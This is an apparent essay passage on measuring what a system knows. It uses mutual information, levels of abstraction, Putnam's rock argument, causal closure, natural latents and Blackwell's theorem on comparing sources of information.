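The amount is in bits. The share runs from 0 to 1, since a system's information about the domain cannot exceed the domain's entropy. If H(f(W)) is zero, the share is undefined.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, numbered 1 to 8. A computer has a register, a small store inside its processor, which records whether the object is in the first half (places 1 to 4) or the second half (places 5 to 8). Microscopic traces elsewhere in the computer record the object's place within its half (first, second, third or fourth), but not which half it is in. The table gives the amount known, followed by "of" and the entropy of the domain.

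| Description of the computer | Which half | Exact place | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register only | 1 of 1 bit | 1 of 3 bits | 0 of 1 bit |
| Traces only | 0 of 1 bit | 2 of 3 bits | 1 of 1 bit |
| Full microstate | 1 of 1 bit | 3 of 3 bits | 1 of 1 bit |

The register carries no information about whether the number is odd or even, because each half contains two odd and two even places. So the same computer, in the same state, knows everything, a third of what there is to know, or nothing, depending on the question, even if the description of the computer stays the same.

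The amount never rises when either level becomes coarser. As with the colour of the toy rock, the data processing inequality guarantees this for the system: if g′ is coarser than g, then

I(g′(M); f(W)) ≤ I(g(M); f(W)).

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same argument works for a domain level f′ that is coarser than f. In that case one can also calculate exactly how much is lost:

I(g(M); f(W)) = I(g(M); f′(W)) + I(g(M); f(W) | f′(W)).

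The last term is the system's information about the distinctions that f makes but f′ does not, and it cannot be negative. The full microstate has 3 bits of information about the exact place. Going from the exact place to the half keeps the 1 bit about which half it is and drops the 2 bits about the place within that half.

Coarsening can also preserve all the information about the object. The computer's full microstate includes many details unrelated to the object, such as small fluctuations in fan temperature. Merging states that differ only in these fluctuations keeps all 3 bits.

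Coarsening the system can only lower the share or leave it the same, because the entropy of the domain doesn't change. Coarsening the domain can reduce both the entropy and the amount, so the share can rise or fall. With the register alone, the share is a third when the domain is the exact place. It rises to 1 if the domain is coarsened to the half, and falls to 0 if the domain is coarsened to odd or even.

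A short calculation shows what decides the direction. Write H and H′ for the entropy of the domain before and after coarsening, and s and s′ for the share known before and after. Let d be the share that the system knows of the discarded distinctions, which is the last term in the equation above divided by H − H′. Then

s = (H′/H) s′ + (1 − H′/H) d.

The share a system knows of the original domain is a weighted average of the share it knows of the distinctions that remain and the share it knows of those discarded. If only the half is kept, the register's average is 1/3 = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0. If only odd or even is kept, it is 1/3 = 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2, because someone who already knows that the number is odd still has four places to choose from, and the register narrows these to two. Discarding distinctions therefore raises the share whenever the system knows proportionally less about them than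 about the rest.

This makes the share easy to manipulate, because an examiner can raise it to 1 by dropping every question that the register cannot answer. Dropping questions never increases the amount, but the amount depends heavily on how uncertain the domain was to begin with. If the object were in the first half 99 per cent of the time, the entropy of the half would be only 0.08 bits, so a perfect register would have a share of 1 and an amount of 0.08 bits. It is best to report both numbers, along with the two levels and the probabilities behind them.

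### Which facts a state represents

A share of one third doesn't specify which facts the register has. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, made a similar complaint about the mathematical theory of communication. He pointed out that one can average how much information two messages carry, but not the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He wanted to define what an individual signal conveys.

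On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, and less than 1 given k alone, where k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, there is certain to be some. A chess example shows the role of k. Someone who hears that a knight is not on a certain square learns where it is if they already know that it could be on only one other square. Otherwise they learn only that it is not on the square mentioned.

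A system in state m represents a fact at system level g if the fact holds in every possible world compatible with g(m). If there are finitely many possible worlds and each has a nonzero probability, this is equivalent to the fact having probability 1 given g(m).

The idea is also standard in epistemic logic, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) use it to analyse networks of computers. They assign each processor a "view", which depends only on what has happened to that processor so far. A processor knows a fact if the fact holds whenever the processor has its current view, in any possible run of the network.

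What Halpern and Moses call a view is a system level, and they deliberately leave the choice of view open. It could be the processor's complete history, its current state or only the contents of its memory. The choice affects what the processor knows. A processor whose view is its complete history never forgets, but one whose view is its current state can, because different histories may lead to the same state.

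In the example of the eight places, a register that contains "first half" represents the facts that the object is in one of places 1 to 4 and that it is not in place 7. If the object is in place 3, the full microstate represents that fact, but the register doesn't.

Coarsening the description of a system can remove single facts from what its state represents, but it can't add any. A coarser description of a state is compatible with every world that the finer one allows, and perhaps with others. If a fact holds in all the worlds in the larger set, it also holds in all the worlds in the smaller one, so the state represents under the fine description every fact it represents under the coarse one.

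Coarsening the domain shortens the list of facts in a different way. A fact belongs to a domain level if it never separates two worlds that the level treats as the same. With eight places, there are 2⁸ = 256 facts about the object's position, one for each set of places, including the fact that is always true and the one that is always false. If the domain level distinguishes only which half the object is in, four of these facts remain. The system still represents any remaining fact that it represented before.

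Facts about knowledge itself are an exception. Halpern and Moses say that the complete history gives a processor at least as much knowledge as any other view, but they restrict this claim to "ground" facts, which do not involve what processors know. The restriction is necessary because, in their logic, a processor that does not know something knows that it doesn't. The computer knows, at the level of the register, that it does not know the exact place. At the level of the full microstate it does know the place, so it cannot know that it doesn't.

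Halpern and Moses and Dretske also disagree about facts that are true in every possible world. Halpern and Moses credit even a processor whose view is always the same, whatever happens, with knowing everything that is true throughout the system. Dretske excludes such facts by requiring that a known fact had a probability of less than 1 beforehand. His version matches the measure in bits, which is zero for a domain with zero entropy. It also avoids attributing to every rock knowledge of whatever the analyst holds fixed.

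### Thresholds below certainty

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske, points out that hardly any real instrument meets the requirement of certainty. A Geiger counter sometimes clicks without a particle and sometimes misses one, but it would be absurd to say that an experiment with a Geiger counter conveys no information. One alternative is to say that a state represents a fact if it makes the fact at least 90 per cent probable.

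Dretske gave three reasons against setting the threshold for information below certainty, for example at 90 per cent. First, a signal might make each of two facts 91 per cent probable but their combination less than 90 per cent probable, so it would carry both pieces of information separately but not together. Second, information could disappear along a chain of copies. If C makes B 91 per cent probable and B makes A 91 per cent probable, C may make A only about 83 per cent probable, although each link meets the threshold. Third, any particular threshold seems arbitrary. If someone draws a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, knowing the contents of the bag is not enough to know that the ball is red.

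Suppes accepted that people are rightly more doubtful about a conclusion that depends on many uncertain premises, and that information decays as it passes from person to person. Neither troubled him, and he seems right about both, at least for information in the everyday sense. But he was defending the idea that information comes in degrees, which does not require a threshold. Once someone adds a threshold, the choice of level creates a further problem.

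Suppose a barometer reads "low" on 100 occasions, and rain follows on 92 of them. The needle is stuck on 10 of these occasions, and rain follows on only 5 of those. The needle is working on the other 90, and rain follows on 87, or about 97 per cent. Now consider an occasion when the needle is stuck. At a level of abstraction that includes only the reading, the barometer's state makes rain 92 per cent probable, so with a 90 per cent threshold it represents rain. At a level that also includes the needle's condition, the same state makes rain only 50 per cent probable, so it doesn't represent rain. Leaving out the needle's condition therefore adds a fact about what the barometer represents. Requiring that a state represent only what is true would not prevent this, because rain does follow on 5 of the 10 occasions when the needle is stuck.

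The reason is that the probability under a coarse description is a weighted average of the probabilities under the finer ones:

0.92 = 0.9 × 87/90 + 0.1 × 5/10.

An average can be above 90 per cent when one of its components is far below. But an average of probabilities can equal 1 only if every component with nonzero weight equals 1, so requiring certainty avoids the problem. Raising the threshold only to 95 per cent does not help, because the coarse description then represents rain on none of the 100 occasions, while the finer one represents it on the 90 when the needle works. Coarsening can therefore add facts at one threshold and remove them at another.

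Mutual information does not have this problem in the barometer example. If we know only that the reading is "low", the remaining uncertainty about rain is 0.40 bits. A finer description that includes the needle's condition lowers this to 0.29 bits on average. The uncertainty rises to 1 bit when the needle is stuck, but it falls to 0.21 bits in the much more common case where the needle works.

One could repair the threshold by fixing a finest level in advance and requiring the probability to reach 90 per cent in every fine group that a coarse description covers. "Low" would then not represent rain, because it covers the stuck needle. By the same argument as before, coarsening could again only remove facts. However, someone would have to decide how fine that level is, and Dretske's problem about combinations of facts would remain.

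Dretske kept the requirement of certainty but restricted the possibilities that knowledge has to rule out. Any gauge could mislead if its spring weakened or a prankster interfered. He held that people who use a gauge treat the condition of the spring and the absence of interference as fixed, and he called this fixed background the channel conditions. He admitted that deciding what counts as fixed is partly pragmatic, and compared it to calling a refrigerator empty without counting the air molecules. Suppes replied that scientists developed the theory of error because some errors persist whatever anyone does to eliminate them. He thought that someone looking at a pressure gauge could know at most the reading, not the pressure in the boiler.

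Suppes has the stronger argument about the barometer. Even if we assume the needle works, no rain follows on 3 occasions in 90, and we would have to exclude those too before "low" could represent rain. It is more natural to say that the reading represents low air pressure, if the instrument is good enough, and that low pressure makes rain likely. The certainty condition works well for records like the register, which are correct in every world under study. For instruments that are sometimes wrong, it is safer to give the probabilities or the number of bits than to convert them into a list of represented facts.

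### Imprecise measurement

In a comment on Flint's post about the computer and its metal case, Adam Shimi expected the case's mutual information with the object to disappear when the measurements become less precise. He thought the record in memory was far more robust.

A toy model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the memory stores one bit in 1,001 electrons, all of which are in one position for 0 and another for 1, and that the case stores the same bit in a single electron. With perfect measurement, each contains 1 bit. Now suppose that the tester's instrument misreads each electron 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others. From the case, the tester gets

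1 − H(0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits.

The tester can take the majority of the 1,001 readings in the memory. This majority will be wrong less than once in a billion times, so it gives the tester almost the whole bit. A noisy measurement isn't strictly a partition, because the same state can give different readings. But the data processing inequality also covers random processing, so noise never adds information.

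In the model, the memory is robust because it stores the bit many times, and a case could do the same. If sunlight had bleached the paint everywhere except behind the object, anyone could see from the case where the object had been. Even a faint imprint might survive poor measurement if it were repeated across enough atoms. Shimi's expectation is plausible for an ordinary metal case, but someone would have to test it, because it depends on how the light affects the metal.

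The computer's knowledge also disappears if the level is too coarse. To a person looking at its closed case from across the room, all the possible contents of its memory look the same, so at that level the computer knows no more about the object than the case does. The two differ at a wide range of levels between individual electrons and the view from across the room, where the memory still has the information and the case has lost it. Plotting the amount known against the precision of the measurement would show this better than a figure for any one level. Whether this difference makes some of those levels more legitimate than others is a separate question.

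### Facts that two parts hold together

The parts of a system may know less separately than they do together. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a game of chess along the columns of the board, seeing which pieces are in each column but not which rows they are in. A bishop's move then looks like a rook's move across the board, and captures seem to happen at random. Watching along the rows is just as confusing. Someone who combines the two views can reconstruct the game, provided each pawn has its own label. Without labels, pawns on a2 and b3 would look the same from both directions as pawns on a3 and b2.

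Each view of the chessboard reveals something by itself. With the one-time pad, the cipher that Varma used in his objection about noise, the parts can reveal nothing at all. Let A be a bit that records which half the object is in, with both halves equally likely. Let B be the result of a fair coin toss, and let C be 0 if A and B are the same and 1 if they differ. One chip stores B and another stores C. The chip with B has no information about the object, since the coin had nothing to do with it. The chip with C has none either, because C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever half the object is in. But anyone who reads both chips can work out A:

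I(B; A) = 0, I(C; A) = 0, I((B, C); A) = 1.

The condition for single facts gives the same result. There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of A and B. Each chip's state is compatible with two of them, one with the object in the first half and one with it in the second. Only one world is compatible with both chips' states. Halpern and Moses say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact holds in every world compatible with all its members' views. In a simpler example of theirs, one member knows a fact and another knows that it implies a second fact, so the group has distributed knowledge of the second fact even if no member knows it.

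Communication can turn distributed knowledge into knowledge that one member has. If the first chip sends B to the second, the second chip has everything it needs to determine A. Halpern and Moses call this "fact discovery". Together, the two chips have 1 bit about the object both before and after the message.

We therefore cannot find out how much a system knows by adding up what its parts know. The register has 1 bit of information about the object's exact place and the traces have 2, and together they have 3. But two identical copies of the register, with 1 bit each, still have only 1 bit together, and the two chips have no information separately but 1 bit together. A tester who examined a machine chip by chip and found no information about the object on any chip could not conclude that the machine did not know where the object was.

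The number of groups in a partition is also a poor guide to how much information it preserves. Recording only whether the two chips match reduces their four joint states to two groups but keeps the whole bit about the object, whereas recording only what is on the first chip also leaves two groups but loses the bit completely.

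## Which levels of description are legitimate

So far, any grouping of a system's states has counted as a level of abstraction. One objection is that this makes representation trivial. If an observer may group a rock's states in any way, some grouping will make the rock represent whatever fact the observer likes.

Suppose an observer tosses a coin eight times beside a rock and records the rock's exact microscopic state after each toss. The atoms keep jiggling, so the eight states all differ. The observer then puts the states that occurred with heads into one group and the states that occurred with tails into another. The rock's group now matches the coin every time, and if four of the tosses came up heads, a calculation from these records alone gives 1 bit of mutual information between the group and the coin. But the grouping can't help predict the ninth toss, because the rock will be in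 a new state, and the observer will have to look at the coin to know which group that state belongs in.

Mutual information handles this case well if one uses the probabilities of all the states the rock could be in. If the coin leaves no trace on the rock, the rock's full microstate shares no information with the coin, so by the data processing inequality no grouping of its microstates does either. The objection is stronger for the orbiting rock and the computer's metal case, where light has left an imprint. Some grouping of their microstates picks out the imprint, and the definition of a level does not exclude that grouping.

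### Putnam's rock

Philosophers of mind have argued about a more ambitious version. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every such automaton. Chalmers (1996), who rejects the conclusion, reconstructs the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* It goes roughly like this:

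1. A system implements an automaton if one can match its physical states to the automaton's states so that the physical states cause one another in the order that the automaton's rule requires.
2. A rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps changing it.
3. One can therefore divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes and collect the rock's states during each minute into seven sets, s₁ to s₇, that do not overlap.
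4. One may combine these sets freely. Take an automaton that alternates between A and B. Let the rock count as being in state a during s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇, and in state b during s₂, s₄ and s₆. It then passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton requires.
5. The laws of physics, together with the outside influences on the rock, determine each stage from the one before, so a causes b and b causes a.

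The same method works for any automaton without inputs. If having a mind were just a matter of implementing the right automaton, the rock would have a mind. Putnam took this as a reason to reject that theory of mind.

Chalmers objects that implementation requires more than a match on one occasion. The rock must go into b whenever it is in a, however it got there. Putnam's fifth step relies on the outside influences that happened to act on the rock that day, and under slightly different ones the rock might have gone from a into some state outside both groups. An automaton may also have states C and D that never come up during the seven minutes, and Putnam's construction gives no reason to think that the rock would behave correctly in those. Chalmers does not object that a and b are unnatural groups of states, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could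 rule them out.

Chalmers then shows how to repair much of the argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. At one dial setting, the clock's states stand for the automaton's actual history. At other settings, they stand for histories that begin from states the actual history never reaches. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, including its counterfactual transitions. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they never respond to anything. Adding inputs only partly solves the problem. If a device that always outputs zero also has a dial and a complete record of its inputs, it implements an automaton that works out whether each input is a prime number before outputting zero.

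Chalmers's eventual solution is to require that the automaton's state be a list of components, that each component have its own region of the physical system, and that every combination of components lead to the right successor state. A false implementation can satisfy this only if each part contains a record of all the others. With three parts, the system triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admits that such systems remain logically possible, and that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

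*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. A trace is the sequence of states on one particular run. Chalmers agrees that traces are easy to implement but denies that implementing one is enough for a mind. Either way, it is not enough for knowledge, as the example of the computer that always writes "5" showed.

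### A waterfall that plays chess

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies differently in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The laws of physics take each initial state of a waterfall to a different final state. If we number n of the initial states from 1 to n, then for any shuffle of those numbers, we can number the final states so that the waterfall carries out the shuffle. The shuffle might encode good chess moves, so under a suitable interpretation the waterfall plays chess.

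Aaronson asks how anybody would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. A program would have to turn a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall and then read a move off the final state, and it seems overwhelmingly likely that this program would solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without one, using similar amounts of time and memory. This suggests testing whether the interpreting program does any worse without the waterfall, which does not depend on anyone's point of view.

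Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, take a similar precaution. To find the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, they translate problems into one another. If the translating program had as much time as the problems require, it could solve each one itself, and every problem would count as hardest. The theorists therefore allow the program only a tiny working memory.

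The observer with the coin fails Aaronson's test because the rock added nothing to what the observer had already learned from the coin. The orbiting rock passes because no interpreter, however clever, could recover what its imprint reveals about events on Earth without the rock. So the test separates rocks that carry a trace from rocks that don't, but it leaves open how much computation an interpreter may use to decode a real trace.

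### Levels that predict themselves

Flint tried to exclude stray imprints by restricting which groupings are allowed. In what he calls a digital abstraction layer, knowing which group the system is in now is enough to predict which group it will be in next. The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in a huge number of ways, but engineers sort these arrangements into two groups, high and low. Anyone who knows which cells are high and which are low can work out the next instruction and its result without knowing where the electrons are. The atoms of a DNA base can also be arranged in many ways, but a biologist distinguishes only A, C, G and T, so each base carries at most 2 bits.

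Flint gives the example of a version of the Game of Life that runs inside the Game of Life. Each large cell consists of many thousands of small ones, with machinery that carries signals between neighbouring large cells. The large pattern follows the ordinary rules of the game if we group the small configurations by which large cells are on. If we instead group them by whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells, we can't predict which rows will be odd or even next.

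Whether the number of live cells is odd or even can be a good level of description. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) discusses a simpler system, rule 150, in which the cells form a ring. A cell is on at the next step if it and its two neighbours include an odd number of live cells now. Each live cell is counted in three updates, its own and its two neighbours', so whether the total is odd or even never changes. Whether a grouping predicts itself depends on the dynamics, so one can't tell from the grouping alone.

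A system that cycles through four states, 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, shows the difference. If the groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}, each group always leads to the other, so the grouping is closed, meaning that the current group predicts the next one as well as the exact state would. If the groups are {0, 1} and {2, 3}, a system in the first group stays there if it is in state 0 but leaves if it is in state 1. When all four states are equally likely, the current group gives 0 bits of information about the next group, while the exact state gives 1 bit.

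An observer who remembers the past can do better. If we call {0, 1} low and {2, 3} high, the system goes low, low, high, high, and repeats. Two lows in a row mean that the next group is high, and a low followed by a high means another high. Even with this poor grouping, two successive observations are enough to identify the exact state.

Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* uses this process of refinement to define a macrostate. In physics, a macrostate is a group of microscopic states that agree on a few large-scale variables, such as pressure and volume. Shalizi and Moore object to the view, held by some physicists, that macrostates reflect only what people happen not to know, because it implies that an ice cube melts when someone becomes ignorant enough about it. They propose that observers start with whatever variables they can measure and care about. If those variables do not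 predict their own future as well as they could, the observers add the variables' past values or new variables. For instance, the magnetic field applied to a piece of iron and the iron's present magnetisation together determine how the iron will respond, but the field alone does not. Given the initial variables, the dynamics determine a unique coarsest description that keeps all the available information about their future.

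The requirement to keep that information is essential because anyone can get perfect closure by putting every state into a single group and correctly predicting that the system will stay there.

Rosas and colleagues define closure for a coarse process Z, computed from a fine process X, by the condition

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

The fine details then add nothing to the predictions. Because the whole past counts, the grouping {0, 1} and {2, 3} passes this test although it fails Flint's. A music player on shuffle, described only by the song now playing, would fail both because the hidden queue determines the next song and the songs already played do not. A gas whose molecules hop at random between two chambers passes, because the number of molecules in each chamber evolves in the same way whichever molecules they are. An experimenter who sets that number therefore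 has as much control over its future as anyone could have.

Closure still admits far more levels than we would associate with knowledge. If part of a system produces pure noise, a description of the noise alone is closed, because nothing else in the system helps predict it. A description of any quantity that never changes is also closed, which is a problem for Flint's test. Suppose a photon from the object permanently breaks a chemical bond in the computer's case. If we group the case's states by whether that bond is intact, the current group perfectly predicts the next one, so the grouping is a digital abstraction layer, and it carries information about the object. Flint's test excludes only the imprints that heat soon scrambles. Rosas and colleagues dismiss the noise as computationally trivial, but they would count the bond as storing a bit, as they do with oddness in rule 150.

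Flint's test is also too strict, because no system is closed while it is learning. When the camera records the object, the next contents of the memory depend on the incoming light, which can't be predicted from the present contents. For the computer to pass, the test must let the prediction depend on the system's inputs as well as its current group.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty measures of whether a high-level explanation fits a system. The tests used ten systems with agreed high-level explanations, along with versions in which the match between system and explanation had been spoiled in various ways. Only causal measures reliably told the good matches from the spoiled ones. These measures involve changing a variable in the high-level model, making the corresponding change in the underlying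 system, and comparing the results. Even these were reliable only if they also involved changing the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that those parts make no difference. This is good evidence that Chalmers's demand for counterfactuals matters in practice. However, the researchers matched the levels by hand and chose systems whose proper level nobody disputed, so their results do not show how to find a level or whether there is only one.

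Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, note that tests of consistency between levels accept degenerate groupings, such as putting everything in a single group. They require the coarser description to be better than the finer one in some chosen respect. In one comparison, they reduce two networks of 450 nodes to nine communities each. On all three of their measures, the first network becomes more cohesive and the second less. Someone still has to decide that cohesion matters, and Liu and Zhang accept that other choices can give different verdicts.

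### Shorter descriptions and better predictions

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail. In the Game of Life, for example, a glider is a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Listing every cell of a 200-by-200 board takes 40,000 bits. If the board contains only a glider, about 20 bits are enough to give its position, shape and direction. From these, anyone can predict that 400 steps later it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, provided that nothing gets in its way. Dennett also allowed for descriptions that are short but sometimes wrong. One person may accept more errors than another in return for a simpler account, and he thought that both could be describing real patterns.

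Shalizi and Moore measure predictive gain as the fraction of the information in a description that bears on its own future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9, or 87 per cent, help to predict the energy one millisecond later. Specifying the exact microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help with prediction even a nanosecond ahead. This is a clear reason to prefer the energy as a level for describing argon. The measure is less helpful in the computer's case, because the broken bond carries a single bit, all of which bears on its future, and so scores 100 per cent.

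These measures don't account for which predictions anyone wants. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, therefore defines a good abstraction relative to a set of questions. He compares the correct answers for the real system with the answers of someone who has only the summary and otherwise assumes as little as possible, and he calls the difference the abstraction's leakiness. If none of the answers depend on the system, every abstraction has zero leakiness. Treating a slope as frictionless leaks very little if the question is how fast a block of ice slides down it, but a great deal if the question is how warm a brick gets as it slides.

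In the discussion of Flint's post, Chris Leong suggested looking for the least complex interpretation under which a system represents the facts in question. This rules out the observer's table in the coin and rock example, because the table needs one entry per toss and is therefore at least as long as the list of results it is supposed to find in the rock. "Read this memory cell" stays the same length however many tosses there are. But Leong's suggestion doesn't rule out the waterfall, because a short program can ignore the water and find the best chess move by trying every continuation, given an enormous amount of time. Aaronson's comparison does rule out this program. Lengths also vary with the programming language, which matters most when the interpretations are short.

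Flint raised another difficulty. The fundamental laws of physics may take a long program to produce, as a random string does, but only the laws would give a reader any power over the world. Leong had proposed scoring facts by their importance, and he doubted that any good definition of knowledge ignores goals.

### Whether observers converge

duck_master thought that knowledge might be ready for action when it is short in terms of "natural abstractions". The phrase comes from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. His hypothesis, as the critical post *Abstractions are not Natural* summarises it, is that there are fairly small summaries, containing the information relevant for prediction, on which a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge. If so, a level could be legitimate because almost any competent observer would end up using it.

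Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make part of this precise in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents that make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents, and ask when one agent can be sure of expressing its latents in terms of the other's.

An introductory post, also called *Natural Latents*, describes an art project in which Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy with only the green ones, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines account for everything the two pictures share, and anyone can read them off either picture alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Alice's whole picture is not one, because nobody could recover her purple lines from Bob's picture. A single green line is not one either, because it does not account for the other green lines.

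The agreement between agents follows from a short argument. Let A and B be the pictures. Let Λ be any variable that accounts for everything they share, so that I(A;B|Λ) = 0, and let Γ be any variable that one can read off A alone and off B alone. Then

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(A;B|Λ) = 0.

The inequality holds because each picture contains all of Γ, so any uncertainty about Γ that remained once Λ was known would be information the pictures still shared. Γ is therefore a function of Λ. If two agents each have a natural latent, each latent is a function of the other, so the agents can translate between them.

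A later version of the paper, *Natural Latents* (2025), calls the conditions necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation. It also gives an informal reason to expect real systems to use natural latents. The green lines are the least Carol has to remember from Alice's picture to predict Bob's. They are also the most she could recover no matter which picture she lost.

Exact natural latents exist only under special conditions. Take two bits that each come up 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90 per cent of the time. They share about 0.53 bits of information but have no exact natural latent. All four combinations occur, so any variable that can be determined from either bit alone must be constant, and a constant can't account for the correlation between them. But if a thousand noisy copies of one hidden bit are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority of any five hundred will almost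 certainly reveal it, and the hidden bit very nearly satisfies both conditions. Repetition also made the 1,001 electrons in the toy memory robust.

The programme remains largely theoretical. Wentworth's progress report for 2025, *The Plan*, lists natural latents as the main work of 2023 and 2024, and the natural latents paper calls its conditions a first step. An earlier critique, *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, objected that empirical tests had been the original motivation but seemed hardly closer than two years before. The reply was that there is plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it is easy to show to others. It added that for the details still unsettled, it is hard to know what an experiment is measuring.

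A more basic objection is that the theorem starts from agents who already share their observations and predictions, which a bat and a physicist do not. Even if many AI models turn out to have similar internal concepts, most of them learned from data produced by human instruments and human writing, so the similarity may reflect the data as much as the world. Critics also expect natural latents to be everywhere, including in the lives of obscure microbes that nobody needs to think about. Defenders answer that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. That may well be true, but it means selecting latents by the size of the region where they are natural, and someone has to explain why size matters.

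### Objective levels and people's purposes

If good levels were purely objective, physics alone would pick them out. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem* applies this standard when it criticizes some mainstream approaches to statistical mechanics and quantum mechanics for singling out their groupings by nonphysical means. Closure and natural latents come closest to meeting the standard, since whether a grouping predicts itself doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But neither gives a unique answer, because Shalizi and Moore have to start with someone's choice of variables, and a natural latent depends on which parts of the world one compares.

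The opposite view is that levels are good only relative to what an observer wants or is able to do. Millidge's questions are one version of this view. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) instead emphasises the observer's limits, and treats two observations as the same if an agent with finite memory and energy cannot tell them apart by their causal consequences. Li notes that an agent that treated every camera image as unique would almost never meet the same situation twice, and so could not learn what usually follows. The paper also derives language and logic from an energy budget, which is far more speculative. An observer's purposes do not explain everything about which levels are good, because whether the groups {0, 1} and {2, 3} predict the next group does not depend on what the observer wants.

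The most defensible position is that many levels are objective, and which one to use depends on one's purpose. In an example from Rosas and colleagues, a walker moves at random around a network of communities. Its position can be described at three nested levels, by its exact node, its community, or only the size of that community. At each level, the current description predicts later ones as well as finer details would. Shalizi and Moore likewise hold that thermodynamics and fluid mechanics coexist because they answer different questions about the same fluid. Chalmers expects a brain to implement many automata at once, each of them objectively, and thinks that which one people mention depends on their interests. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow one system to implement even several complex automata.

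This position answers Putnam because it excludes groupings that merely match one run, but it does not exclude the broken bond in the computer's case. The bond's current group predicts its later one, and its two groups carry information about the object on every run. The interpretation is also short, because picking out one bond among 10²⁴ takes about 80 bits. So if knowledge is mutual information, the case has some knowledge of the object at a legitimate level. The computer's memory differs from the case mainly in how easily someone can find and use the record.

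## What it means for one system to know more than another

Even when people agree on how finely to describe two systems and the facts about the world, it may be unclear which system knows more. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in the front or back half of a shipping container, and two computers each keep a record of where it is. The noisy record always gives an answer, which is right 90 per cent of the time. The patchy record is right 60 per cent of the time and blank otherwise. But the patchy record carries more information about the object's location, 0.6 bits against about 0.53.

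But someone who has to guess the half will be right 90 per cent of the time with the noisy record and only 80 per cent of the time with the patchy one, tossing a coin whenever it is blank. Suppose instead that nobody has to guess, and that a right guess earns £1 and a wrong one costs £10. The noisy record is then useless, because following it loses 10 pence a time on average, while following the patchy record earns 60 pence.

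Treanor doubts that two people's knowledge could be impossible to compare. It may be hard to say whether a topologist or a set theorist knows more mathematics, but a set theorist clearly knows more about set theory than a beginner knows about topology, so the two fields can't be incomparable in size. If brain damage left one of two people knowing only about their home town, the other would obviously know more. Treanor finds it unintelligible that two people's knowledge could stop being comparable as the amounts became closer.

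Treanor allows that knowledge might be like hardness. One stone is harder than another if it can scratch the other without being scratched, and there may be no further fact about how much hardness each stone has. Statisticians use a test of this kind to compare sources of information.

### Blackwell's theorem

Suppose the patchy record were blank only 20 per cent of the time. Its user could fill in each blank by tossing a coin, and half of those answers would be wrong. The completed record would then be wrong 10 per cent of the time, like the noisy record, so its user could do anything that a user of the noisy record could do. Statisticians would call the noisy record a garbling of the patchy one.

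In general, let S be the fact in question and let B and C be two sources of information about it. B is a garbling of C if there are probabilities q(b|c), the same whatever the value of S, such that

P(b|s) = Σ q(b|c) P(c|s)

for every b and s, where the sum runs over the values c of C. This means that someone who sees only C can produce a signal that depends on S in the same way as B does. For example, one can turn a source that is right 80 per cent of the time into one that is right 60 per cent of the time by reversing one answer in three at random.

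Blackwell's theorem states that C is at least as good as B for every decision about S if and only if B is a garbling of C. "Every decision" covers any set of available actions, any payoffs that depend on the action and on S, and any initial probabilities for S. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended earlier results to sources with infinitely many possible outputs. It also showed that, if S has only two values, the sources can be compared by how often each leads to the two possible kinds of error, such as false alarms and misses.

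One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If B is a garbling of C, a person with C can simulate B and then follow whatever rule they would have used with B. The other half uses geometry, with the probabilities P(b|s) as the coordinates of a point. The garblings of C form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also a garbling of C. If B is not a garbling of C, its point lies outside this set, and a flat surface separates the two. The equation of that surface gives the payoffs for a decision in which a person can get a higher expected payoff with B than with any rule using C.

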